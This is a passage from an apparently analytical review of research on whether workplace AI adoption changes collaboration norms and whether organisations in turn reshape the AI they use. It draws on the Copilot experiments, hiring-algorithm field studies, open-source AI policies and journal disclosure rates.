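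Those figures allow a rough test of whether adoption changes approval or approval leads to adoption. The average penalty at the Chinese company should be about 0.59 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.02 = 0.28 standard deviations, close to the 0.31 that the study found. If people who already approved of AI simply adopted it first, and using it changed nobody's mind, a similar company where almost everyone used AI would still have an average penalty of about 0.28, because its later adopters would still disapprove. If people stop disapproving once they use AI, the penalty should fall to about 0.03. Butler and colleagues estimated a penalty of 0.07 at Microsoft, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their results rule out one as large as the Chinese company's.

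This favours claim B, but only if Microsoft's engineers would once have reacted as the Chinese engineers did. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and its staff may have been more sympathetic from the start. Some reviewers may also have missed the label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code. In a sample of written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 12% of comments on code labelled as AI-assisted and 3% of comments on the rest, so at least some noticed the label. Almog's study is another reason for caution, because its freelancers still penalised each other for relying on AI after they had all used it to do the same job. The best test would be to repeat the Microsoft experiment several times at a company that is just starting to use AI.

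Reports from Britain also suggest that disapproval is fading. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* presents the results of a 12-month "pulse check" on AI at work. Keiichi Nakata, a professor there, told HRreview that people were more comfortable discussing AI than a year earlier, although some stigma remained. He thought people confident in their own expertise could talk about it freely, while those who feared AI did their job better might hide it.

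Whether people disclose AI use also depends on whom they are telling. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* described a company that encouraged AI use, and situations where people would tell colleagues about it but not clients. One lecturer wouldn't tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they "are in love with AI and won't hear anything bad against it". Where enthusiasm for AI is the norm, people have a reason to hide their disappointments instead of their AI use, so surveys there may make AI's effects on workplace culture look better than they are.

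## What experiments and activity records show about working together

People who say AI has changed how they work with colleagues may misremember how they worked before. Software that times their email or logs their comments on other people's code avoids this problem. But these records cover only practices, and can't show whether anyone would disapprove of a colleague who kept to the old ways.

A changed practice is only a possible first step towards a changed norm, so it does not establish claim B, that AI adoption changes norms. A team that holds fewer meetings may come to expect fewer, and eventually resent people who call them. If a practice does not change during a study, that is evidence against strong determinism over that period, because a technology that determines how people work together should change what they do. It is weaker evidence that the norm has not changed, since a team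 can keep holding its Monday meeting for months after everyone has decided it is pointless.

### A lottery for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings) and Word (documents). *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, most of them in the United States or Europe. Each firm chose who took part, and a lottery decided which participants got a licence. The firms handed out licences between September 2023 and April 2024, and the researchers then used Microsoft's activity records to follow both groups for up to 24 weeks.

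The participants were mostly analysts, project managers and other professionals in the early or middle part of their careers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, report that most firms left out the staff with the highest priority for Copilot, because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence.

Before the experiment, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email. In the latest version of the study, revised in November 2025, Dillon and colleagues report that 80% of the licence-holders used Copilot and that these users spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the experiment. The users also worked less outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no other change in how much work people did or what it consisted of.

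The May 2025 version put the email saving at 3.6 hours, mainly because it defined a user more narrowly. The average saving across everyone with a licence was 1.29 hours. The May version in effect divided this by the share of regular users alone, roughly 36%, which counted time saved by occasional users as if regular users had saved it. Dividing by 80% instead gives 1.6 hours, much closer to the revised figure.

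The May version also has the details on meetings and documents. The last column here, calculated from its standard errors, shows the range of effects compatible with the data:

| Weekly measure | Before | Average effect of a licence | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 hours | −1.29 | −1.66 to −0.92 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 hours | −0.30 | −0.41 to −0.19 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.10 | −0.33 to 0.14 |
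| Scheduled Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | +0.08 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Recurring Teams meetings | 2.32 hours | +0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Work in Word | 1.63 hours | +0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

Licence-holders replied to about as many conversations as before, and about as quickly, so their correspondents may not have noticed any difference.

The result for meetings is unusually precise and rules out an average fall of more than about a minute a week. The result for Word is much less precise because over half of the participants rarely used the program, and an increase of 18% is compatible with the data.

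An average can hide large changes among a few people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed American adults in summer 2026 and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours that workers said AI saved them. But if 9% of the licence-holders in Microsoft's experiment had cut an hour of meetings a week and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by about five minutes, and the data also rule out a fall of that size.

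Microsoft sells Copilot and supplied the records, so the time savings need close scrutiny. Its commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt the finding on meetings, which does little to help sell the product.

### What people could change alone

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for why email changed but meetings didn't. One is that opposite effects cancelled out. AI might let people finish some meetings sooner, but also make meetings useful for more kinds of work, such as drafting a document together. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but they mostly didn't. Large meetings became slightly more common, but mainly in the first month, when many firms were probably training people to use Copilot.

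They favour the other explanation, which is that people changed what they could change by themselves. Anyone can change how they read their inbox, but shortening a meeting or changing who writes a report requires "coordinating with colleagues and agreeing on new norms".

One small result fits this. Before the experiment, participants arrived at least five minutes late or left at least five minutes early at 31% of their Teams meetings, and a Copilot licence raised this by half a percentage point. A person can leave a meeting early without anyone's agreement, perhaps counting on Copilot to summarise the rest. For someone with ten meetings a week, the increase amounts to one extra meeting joined late or left early every 20 weeks.

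Documents that several people worked on were finished about 42 hours sooner, from an average of 288 hours, when the main editor had a Copilot licence. Documents with a single author took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits. Some shared work therefore sped up, but there was no sign that colleagues had agreed to divide it differently.

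The experiment also had little chance of changing a team's norms, because few people in each team had Copilot. For half of the participants, fewer than 12% of their closest colleagues had a licence. The comparison therefore measures how a meeting changes when one more person has a licence, not when everyone there has one. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects among participants with more licensed colleagues, but even in that half of the sample, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had a licence.

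Some changes in how a team works may happen only if every member has access to the AI tool. For example, a team might cancel its weekly update only if all its members could read an AI summary instead. If each of a worker's seven close colleagues independently had a 37% chance of holding a licence, all seven would have one in about 1 in 1,000 cases (0.37⁷).

The records contain better evidence for claim A, that existing norms affect adoption. Licence-holders' firms accounted for about 26% of the variation in how regularly they used Copilot, compared with 12% for their own earlier habits of emailing, meeting and writing. At firms where more licence-holders used Copilot, users also relied on it more in Teams, but not in Outlook. We would expect this if people hesitate to use AI in front of others until others do too. But people who spent more time in meetings also tended to use Copilot more,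 so a firm with many meetings could show the same pattern without any norm.

### Maintainers on either side of a cut-off

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and modify. People who may never meet write much of it together. Most of them work through GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website that records nearly everything contributors do there. Each project has maintainers, who decide which contributions to accept and handle users' requests.

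GitHub Copilot, a separate product from the office assistant, suggests code as a programmer types. When GitHub began charging for it in June 2022, the company kept it free for maintainers of leading projects. GitHub chose the projects with a secret ranking, which let Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, compare maintainers whose projects had just qualified with others whose projects had just missed out. Their method, called a regression discontinuity, uses this equation:

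A = β₀ + β₁·E + β₂·R + β₃·E·R + error

A is the share of a developer's GitHub activity that goes to one type of work, such as coding. R is the project's distance from the cut-off, and E is 1 for maintainers who qualify for free access and 0 for the rest. The terms with β₂ and β₃ allow this share to change gradually with rank on each side of the cut-off. β₁ is the jump at the cut-off, which free access should explain if nothing else changes there.

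That assumption looks sound. Developers knew neither the formula nor the cut-off, so they could hardly have arranged to qualify, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of projects just on the qualifying side. Maintainers within 100 places of the cut-off should therefore be similar in skill and in enthusiasm for AI.

In the April 2025 version, free access shifted maintainers' activity towards coding and away from project management. Coding includes uploading changes, copying a project to develop it in a new direction, and proposing changes to other people's projects. Project management includes discussing faults and requests with users, planning, and reviewing contributions. Maintainers also did relatively more work on their own and explored more. Less skilled developers changed the most. The effects lasted for the two years of the study and were similar for employees and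 volunteers.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a brief on the research, presents this as letting developers spend more time on the work they prefer. Earlier surveys support that view, as maintainers complained of having too little time for code and too much management. People waiting for an answer about a fault may be less happy with the change.

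Project management can fall as a share of maintainers' activity even if they help as many people as before. On average, 44% of their activity was coding and 37% was project management. If a maintainer with 100 activities in those proportions uses Copilot to do 20 more pieces of coding and changes nothing else, coding rises to 53% of the total (64 of 120) and project management falls to 31% (37 of 120). The results therefore show that the balance of work shifted, but not whether the amount of collaboration fell.

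β₁ also measures the effect of qualifying for free access, which many maintainers didn't know they had. GitHub sent no message telling them, and only 16% of leading developers used Copilot at all in the first year. The effect on those who took it up because it was free must have been much larger than the average jump.

Researchers could also use public open-source exchanges to test whether a norm has changed. Users often expect a maintainer to reply to a reasonable request, and some complain when no reply comes. Researchers could count these complaints and see whether they become less frequent in projects with heavy AI use. This would measure disapproval directly and cost far less than another survey.

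### Why offices and open source might differ

In *AI and jobs*, a research review, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) contrast open-source projects, where developers reorganised their work, with traditional companies, where individuals became more productive and little else changed. They attribute the difference to "organizational inertia".

The two studies differ in too many ways to be treated as another case like Barley's hospitals, where similar technology led to different outcomes. One tool writes code, while the other mostly handles correspondence and meetings. Hoffmann and colleagues had two years of data, while Dillon and colleagues had about six months. GitHub also made all of a qualifying project's maintainers eligible together, whereas the office study chose individuals by lottery.

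Whether people can change something alone explains both results without assuming inertia. A maintainer can leave a request for tomorrow and write code instead without consulting anyone, but an employee can't halve the length of an eight-person meeting on their own. This would also explain why paid maintainers changed in much the same way as volunteers, since both control how they respond to requests.

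If that is right, AI will first weaken the kinds of cooperation that depend on one person's willingness, such as asking for advice, reviewing a colleague's work or teaching a newcomer. Cooperation scheduled in everyone's calendar will last longer. The interviews in which engineers said they had stopped taking questions to colleagues would then be compatible with the finding that meeting time didn't change. Microsoft's measure of meeting time left out spontaneous calls, where people ask many quick questions. The number of email replies didn't change either, which is some evidence that people hadn't stopped consulting each other in writing, but the data came from the early months of the tool, when it was weaker.

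### Later surveys and longer records

By November 2026, far better AI had been in offices for years, and Gallup's polling showed a similar pattern. Kemp reports that frequent users spent less time writing and searching for information than before they used AI at work, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. A change should be easiest to find among frequent users, but they were relying on memory. Someone who now asks a chatbot what they once asked a colleague might describe this as less searching without thinking of it as less collaboration.

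Other Gallup results can make the gap between individual and collective change look larger than it is. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees thought it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but AI users rarely reported transformational changes to work. However, "transformational" is a higher standard than "improved". Only 16% of employees called the effect on productivity extremely positive, so large individual gains were uncommon too.

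Software teams are easier to follow over long periods because their tools keep detailed records. *Evolving with AI* (2026) analyses developers' logs over time, and *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) follows several cases of teams that plan their work in short cycles. Logs can show precisely when one developer's habits changed, but they reveal little about what the rest of the team expects. Studying whole teams is a better way to learn about norms, because norms belong to groups. Even then, changes in productivity are hard to interpret, since a team might produce more by helping each other better or by hardly talking.

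### Too early, or absorbed?

The researchers may have looked too early to see meetings change. Dillon and colleagues take this view, calling their findings "only the beginning of a new era of work". Few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot, and hardly any firm had yet planned how to reorganise around it. The AI was also much weaker than it is now. The GitHub Copilot that Hoffmann and colleagues studied used models from the GPT-3 series and couldn't hold a conversation for most of the study period.

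Agents could have a different effect, because they can take over a colleague's part of the work. An engineer who uses AI to answer email faster still needs the tester, the designer and the reviewer, but one who hands an agent the whole job may not, and can make that change without discussing it with the team. The loneliness on Fiona Fung's team at Anthropic, where engineers work mostly with agents, is an early sign that this can happen, though Anthropic has more reason than other companies to use agents heavily.

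On the other reading, organisations absorb AI without changing how people work together. Staff save time on their own tasks and spend it on more of the same job. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which linked worker surveys in Denmark to employment records, is consistent with this. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise the economic effects as smaller than 1%, even though most employers encouraged chatbots. But this is only indirect evidence about norms, because colleagues can stop helping each other without anyone's pay or hours changing.

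Tyre and Orlikowski's older finding that habits set within months of a technology's arrival supports absorption more directly. In the Microsoft experiment, the time saved on email appeared in the first month and lasted, while meetings changed little. If habits set that quickly, they had already set by six months, and a longer experiment wouldn't have shown more change. Giving AI to whole teams, or replacing an assistant with an agent, might lead people to experiment again.

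The two readings predict different things about later data:

| What researchers could compare | Too early | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in which everyone has had AI for two years, and similar teams without it | Different meetings, reviews and division of work | Faster individual work, with the rest much the same |
| Teams with few AI users and teams with many | Coordination changes more as the share of users rises | The share of users makes little difference |
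| Teams before and after they get agents | Individual and shared work both change | Individual savings grow, and people coordinate as before |

"Too early" is the better reading of the Microsoft experiment, because one person with a licence could hardly have changed a team's expectations. It is less convincing for Gallup's frequent users in late 2026, many of whom have had years to change how they collaborate. It will also be hard to defend if whole teams have worked with capable agents for two years and still divide up work, review it and meet as they did before.

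If some firms adopt AI without changing how they work, comparing new firms with older ones could help to explain why. If older companies keep their meetings out of habit, companies founded since 2023 should work differently from older rivals of the same size. If the new firms work the same way, AI probably fits existing arrangements well enough that nobody has needed to replace them.

If organisations absorb AI without changing how people coordinate, that would count against hard technological determinism and, if it lasted, against soft determinism too. It would also fit poorly with mutual adaptation, which expects organisations to change along with the technology they use. If coordination does change, the views will still disagree about whether it changes in the same way everywhere. Testing that requires many firms with the same tool and different norms. Microsoft's experiment covered 66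 firms and assigned licences by lottery. A ten-minute survey of what colleagues expected of each other, taken before the first licence went out, would have supplied most of the missing information about norms.

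## Whether organisations in turn change the AI they use

The 66 firms in Microsoft's experiment decided who entered the lottery, and their staff decided what to use Copilot for, but Microsoft decided how Copilot worked. A team whose norms had changed might have had no way to make the AI fit them. Claim C, the closed loop, requires a changed norm to alter either later AI use or the AI itself. An organisation can do this in several ways, some of which it keeps even when another company runs and updates the model:

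| What the organisation changes | Example | Control when a supplier runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people use the AI | Reporters ignore software that tracks their readers | Mostly kept, unless the AI comes built into software they need |
| The tasks it does | Recruiters use an AI's scores for games but not for video interviews | Kept |
| Its instructions, data and permissions | A software project writes rules for coding agents | Mostly kept, though an update can change how the model responds |
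| Its training | A shipping organisation alters its prediction algorithm | Limited to what the supplier offers, and possibly lost with the next model |
| The supplier's product | Customers threaten to leave unless a feature changes | Shared with every other customer |

A change in how an organisation uses AI is enough for claim C, but the strong version of mutual adaptation requires a change to the AI itself, even if only to its settings or instructions.

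A few companies now supply the most capable models, and most of their customers can't retrain them freely. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can retrain it freely and keep an old version for as long as it likes. But whenever a better model comes out, it has to repeat the retraining or fall behind. According to *AI disruption of chartering in Danish shipping*, ship-chartering firms in Denmark often choose hybrid arrangements that keep key processes under their own control.

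Pressure on a supplier works best when it comes from large customers who could easily switch to another. If it succeeds, the supplier often changes the product for everyone, so one organisation's norm may affect others that don't share it.

### An algorithm that staff kept correcting

*Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) is a two-year study of an organisation in the international maritime trade that introduced an algorithm for data analysis and prediction. The organisation created new roles and moved some of its experts into improving the algorithm's accuracy, rather than replacing people with it. They audited the algorithm by working out the right answers themselves and comparing these with its output. They also altered the algorithm and how the organisation collected data for it.

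This supports the strong version of mutual adaptation. Introducing the algorithm changed people's roles, and they then modified it. They also kept rearranging the work, whereas Tyre and Orlikowski found that users' efforts to adapt a technology fall off after a few months. A likely reason they continued is that checking the algorithm had become part of somebody's job.

Grønsund and Aanestad's account concerns roles and expertise, so it doesn't show that the algorithm changed a norm which then led staff to change the algorithm. Staff may have come to expect careful checking from each other, but an organisation that wanted accurate predictions would have had reason to correct the algorithm even if nobody's expectations had changed.

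### A hiring cut-off that moved

*Hiring Algorithms* (2019), by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, comes closer to showing a loop of that kind. From October 2018 to April 2019, they observed 110 meetings and 27 selection events at a European multinational they call MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for the company's 100 graduate trainee places.

The human resources (HR) team enforced a norm of fairness, which it understood mainly as the absence of personal bias. It removed CVs from selection events and challenged managers who rejected somebody for not fitting the company's culture. Managers joked about the "bias-police" but generally agreed with the aim.

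The team turned to AI to serve that norm. In a pilot, 40 top-performing employees and more than 350 trainee candidates played games designed to measure their skills and traits, and recorded video interviews. MultiCo's data scientists then built an algorithm that scored applicants by how closely they matched the top performers. Once the system was running, events took this course:

1. The HR team rejected applicants whose game scores fell below a single fixed cut-off, so that everyone faced the same standard. It declined to use the algorithm's scores for the video interviews, which it thought unreliable.
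2. Less popular programmes struggled to meet their hiring targets, and recruiters began to make exceptions. "Can we give him a chance?" they would ask about someone just below the line.
3. Recruiters started to use different cut-offs for different programmes. They could demand at least 85% for management trainees in Germany, where the company had a strong reputation, but couldn't be so choosy about supply trainees in Britain.
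4. The HR manager worried that all these changes were making the process inconsistent. She asked the data scientists for cut-offs that would reflect local conditions but stay fixed for a whole recruitment round.

Using the AI had led the HR team to treat consistency as a much more important part of fairness, and the HR manager then sought new settings for the AI on those grounds. Of these field studies, this one comes closest to showing claim C in full.

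The study's evidence still has limits. Recruiters first moved the cut-off because of hiring targets rather than a new norm. The fieldwork also began after the software went live, so van den Broek and colleagues had to reconstruct what people had meant by fairness before then. In their illustration of the earlier period, an HR professional tells assessors that all candidates must feel they had equal time, which suggests that consistency already mattered to some extent.

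The HR team had changed a setting but not the algorithm's training. To improve the training, it would have needed to know whether the algorithm was wrong. In spring 2019 the HR manager and the head of the data scientists argued about this because human assessors had turned down applicants with match scores of 92%. The HR manager questioned the AI, while her colleague questioned the assessors. MultiCo couldn't settle the argument because it never saw how rejected applicants would have done the job. The maritime organisation could tell what needed changing because it had correct answers to compare with its algorithm's output.

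Some managers feared that the algorithm would fill the company with similar people, so they began to judge candidates on qualities it didn't measure. One manager looked for people who let others speak, because the AI seemed to favour leaders.

Organisations can also bring human judgement back into the algorithm itself. Developers at a large international organisation set out to build a hiring system without relying on hiring experts. Over two years, the developers and experts learned from each other and settled on a practice that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Developers can incorporate such knowledge most easily while they are still building a system, before other customers depend on it. Van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, followed a hiring-AI vendor and its main client for three years and concluded that the technology standardised work practices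 and changed people's values. A determinist would emphasise the standardised practices, while a mutual-adaptation theorist would emphasise the negotiation that led to them.

### Ignoring a tool and pretending to use it

People who dislike a tool often avoid it rather than change it. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), newsroom managers had software installed on every employee's computer to show how many people read each article, and some writers avoided it on principle. Many judges and prosecutors didn't use software that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending, and court staff distrusted tools from for-profit companies.

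Christin's own article, *Algorithms in practice* (2017), calls the gap between intended and actual effects "decoupling". The article supports claim A, because professional norms limited how people used the software. But neither account describes the software changing in response, and Christin told Stanford News that designers don't always follow closely how organisations use their tools. Designers also learn little about what to fix when people ignore a tool without telling them.

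In *Make way for the algorithms*, resistance to a new algorithmic system helped bring about its full adoption. Staff in a sales organisation believed in knowing customers through personal contact and strong relationships. They didn't want the system, so they pretended to go along with it. The technologists who had introduced it presented the change in a favourable light. The staff's pretence made this easier, and the technologists' enthusiasm encouraged more pretence. The organisation ended up relying on predictions from large datasets to understand its customers.

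Changing what counts as knowing a customer, and who has the authority to decide, is close to changing a norm. The old norm also affected how staff first used the system, so influence ran in both directions. But the shift to the new way of knowing customers and the full adoption of the system seem to have happened at the same time, so the study doesn't show that the new norm affected later use.

Soft determinism fits the outcome, since the technology's supporters won, but not how it came about, because the opponents' own tactic helped to defeat them. Open refusal might have worked better, as it did for some of Christin's journalists, though a sales manager can probably insist on a tool more easily than an editor can.

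### ChatGPT in organisations

All these cases involve software that measures or predicts. For generative AI, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses ChatGPT Enterprise records from January 2024 to March 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy and manage centrally. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

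The text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. For organisations that already had ChatGPT in June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so they account for roughly half of the growth.

If organisations gradually learn to use AI, they should use more of it the longer they have had it. If the supplier's updates matter more, use should rise at all organisations at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated sharply among all customers in early 2026, regardless of when they had adopted AI. They attribute this to something that affected customers broadly, beyond the normal growth that follows adoption.

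This gives a determinist some support, because a better model would have that effect, but so would a wave of enthusiasm among managers. The measure also counts text rather than requests, so a model that gave longer answers would raise it even if nobody's behaviour had changed. OpenAI knows when it updated each model and could check whether requests rose on those dates.

Organisations used the same system differently. Six months after adoption, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at their firm, while executives sent fewer. Financial and tax tasks were more common in finance, and sales tasks in retail. Yet when Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, industries looked much more alike, with technical writing, digital work and drafting messages prominent in all of them. This could be because of ChatGPT's particular strengths or because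 most offices need a lot of writing.

The study shows people adapting ChatGPT to their own tasks, which is consistent with most views of technology in organisations. It doesn't measure whether organisations' routines changed, so it can't show mutual adaptation.

### Rules written in response to AI

Open-source projects leave a better record, because they publish their rules and date every revision. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. They also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to such a policy, eight dating from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Maintainers had already revised half of the files.

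Maintainers were responding partly to many AI-written contributions that looked plausible but were worthless. Of the 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI for code and 15% forbid it. About two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier version of the research, found that 78% of 118 policies were permissive, but the increase may only reflect the larger sample.

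Some projects went further. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts code only from its maintainers, and that Ghostty, a terminal program, asks contributors to link their code to a problem the project has already accepted. The paper notes that AI may not have been the only reason for Ladybird's decision.

These are policies rather than norms, but projects also ban and sometimes publicly denounce people who break them, and that kind of disapproval sustains norms.

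A project can also change how AI behaves there by putting its rules in the instructions that coding agents read. This is the most direct way for an organisation's norms to alter a model it doesn't own. Of the 2,000 projects, 775 had files of instructions for coding agents, and Hora and colleagues found rules for contributors in 34 of these files. Some coding agents automatically name themselves as co-author of a change, and some projects forbid this. Even a small group of volunteers can thus override a large supplier's default, provided that contributors' agents read and follow the instructions.

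AI use has therefore led to new rules. For the influence to be mutual, those rules must also change later AI use. The largest test of this comes from academic journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, checked the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025 and estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy, but from 2023 onwards AI-generated text increased at much the same rate in journals with and without one.

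The paper's title overstates the evidence. Of the journals with policies, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it and only 27 prohibited it, so most weren't trying to curb AI use. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so they couldn't compare the same journal before and after. Some policies may have been only weeks old, and the journals that received the most AI-written papers may have been the first to adopt policies.

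Disclosure is a fairer test of these policies. He and Bu examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, about a fortieth of the estimated rate of AI use at that time. Two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all journals had such a policy, so this does not suggest that the policies made a difference. He and Bu suggest that authors may fear damage to their reputation, which would mean that an informal norm against admitting AI use is stronger than the journals' disclosure rules.

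The dated policies in open source would allow a better test. Researchers could compare AI use before and after each project introduced its rule, with projects that had no rule at that point as controls. But Hora and colleagues point out that disclosure rules determine what researchers can observe. Suppose a project receives 100 contributions a month, 40 of them written with AI, and contributors disclose this for 4. After a new rule, 30 are written with AI and contributors disclose this for 18. Disclosed use has more than quadrupled, although actual use has fallen by a quarter. To measure actual use, researchers would need to detect AI in the code itself, as He and Bu tried to do with prose.

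### Whether organisations grow alike

If organisations can alter AI to suit themselves, they may stay different even when they all buy the same model. But they may also grow alike for reasons unrelated to AI. In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three such reasons: pressure from governments and public expectations, imitation of other organisations in uncertain times, and shared professional standards.

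Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, describe another cause of organisations becoming alike, which works from inside the organisation. An AI that learns from all of its supplier's customers and makes decisions for each of them will tend to make the choices that suit the average customer.

Endacott and Leonardi's example is an AI assistant that arranges meetings by email. They interviewed 15 users, and 13 of them again six to nine months later. Many users said they now had far more meetings. One, who worked at a start-up, had previously spent more time on independent creative work. Others thought the assistant ideal for a salesperson or a recruiter, and salespeople were a significant part of its customers.

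The assistant's design is another possible explanation, besides learning from pooled data. The developers built it to arrange as many meetings as possible, so it might have filled people's calendars even if it had learned only from people who have few meetings. Endacott and Leonardi also relied on users' own accounts and didn't measure whether their organisations had become more alike.

A simple calculation shows how far such a tool could go. Suppose that staff at one firm spend 10 hours a week in meetings and staff at another spend 20. Each month, a shared assistant moves both firms a fraction k of the way towards a common pattern, while staff move their own firm a fraction h of the way back towards its old habits. The gap between the firms eventually settles at

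10 × h / (h + k) hours

If k and h are both 0.2, the gap falls to 5 hours. The gap lasts only as long as staff keep correcting the assistant. If they correct it less, with an h of 0.05, the gap falls to 2 hours.

Each customer also has very little influence on the common pattern. With 1,000 customers of equal size, each contributes a thousandth of the data. Customers as a group and the assistant adapt to each other, as mutual adaptation predicts, but any one customer gets an assistant whose behaviour other people have already decided. If the supplier doesn't train on its customers' data, they don't have even that small influence.

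Researchers could distinguish the possible reasons for growing alike by comparing which firms do so, and when:

| Reason | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The technology itself | Firms grow alike even if they use different suppliers and have no contact with each other |
| A shared supplier | Firms with the same supplier grow more alike than firms with different ones, especially just after its updates |
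| Imitation | Firms come to resemble those they watch, whoever supplies them, even where the practice brings no benefit |
| Competition | Firms grow alike faster in competitive markets, partly because those that differ go out of business |

Competition, the mechanism in Dafoe's selection argument, should take longest to show an effect because firms have to fail first. The effect of a shared supplier is the hardest to separate from that of the technology itself, because similar firms may choose the same supplier and rival suppliers may build similar models. The best test would be a forced switch, such as a parent company moving all its subsidiaries to a new supplier. If the subsidiaries' practices then drifted towards those of the new supplier's other customers, that would show that the supplier affects their practices.

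The evidence so far also includes lasting differences between fields. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared rules for the experts who review papers before publication. Of 63 conferences on AI and language processing, 21% prohibited reviewers from using AI, while 58% of 48 medical journals did. Most of the medical journals already subscribed to a common set of ethical recommendations, which may explain why they were stricter. If so, shared professional standards made the journals more like each other and less like AI conferences.

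That counts against the idea that the same technology produces the same rules everywhere. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since He and Bu's results suggest that the amount of AI use can be similar under strict and lax rules.

### When the model keeps changing

Frequent updates to AI models could set off one burst of adaptation after another, or leave people too little time to settle on anything.

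Suppose that every update undoes a team's habits. If the team typically takes a time τ to adjust and updates arrive a time P apart, it completes a share 1 − e^(−P/τ) of the adjustment before the next update. With a τ of six months, the team completes 86% of the adjustment if updates are yearly but only 39% if they are quarterly.

Most model updates won't make all of an organisation's norms obsolete. A team's rule against letting AI write its tests depends on the model being bad at tests and may be obsolete within months, but the expectation that whoever submits code answers for it doesn't depend on any particular model. Norms about people's responsibilities should therefore outlast norms about what AI can't do. Researchers could test this on the open-source policies, 43% of which make the human contributor accountable, by checking whether maintainers revise those passages less often than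 the rest.

The frequent policy revisions suggest that adaptation is continuing. Maintainers have tightened quality controls, clarified what people must disclose and extended their policies to new activities, such as AI-written code reviews. Even customers that had adopted ChatGPT in 2024 were using it much more by early 2026, which could mean that they were still adapting too, though they may just have been using it more in the same ways.

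Updates can also make the adaptation less mutual. The supplier decides when to replace a model, and each customer then has to retest its instructions and adjust its habits. An organisation can spend years adapting like this without its norms ever influencing the model. MultiCo's recruiters could argue about whether 85% was the right cut-off because the score meant the same thing from one month to the next. If the vendor had replaced the scoring model halfway through the recruitment round, they would have had to work out what 85% now meant before they could argue about whether it was fair.
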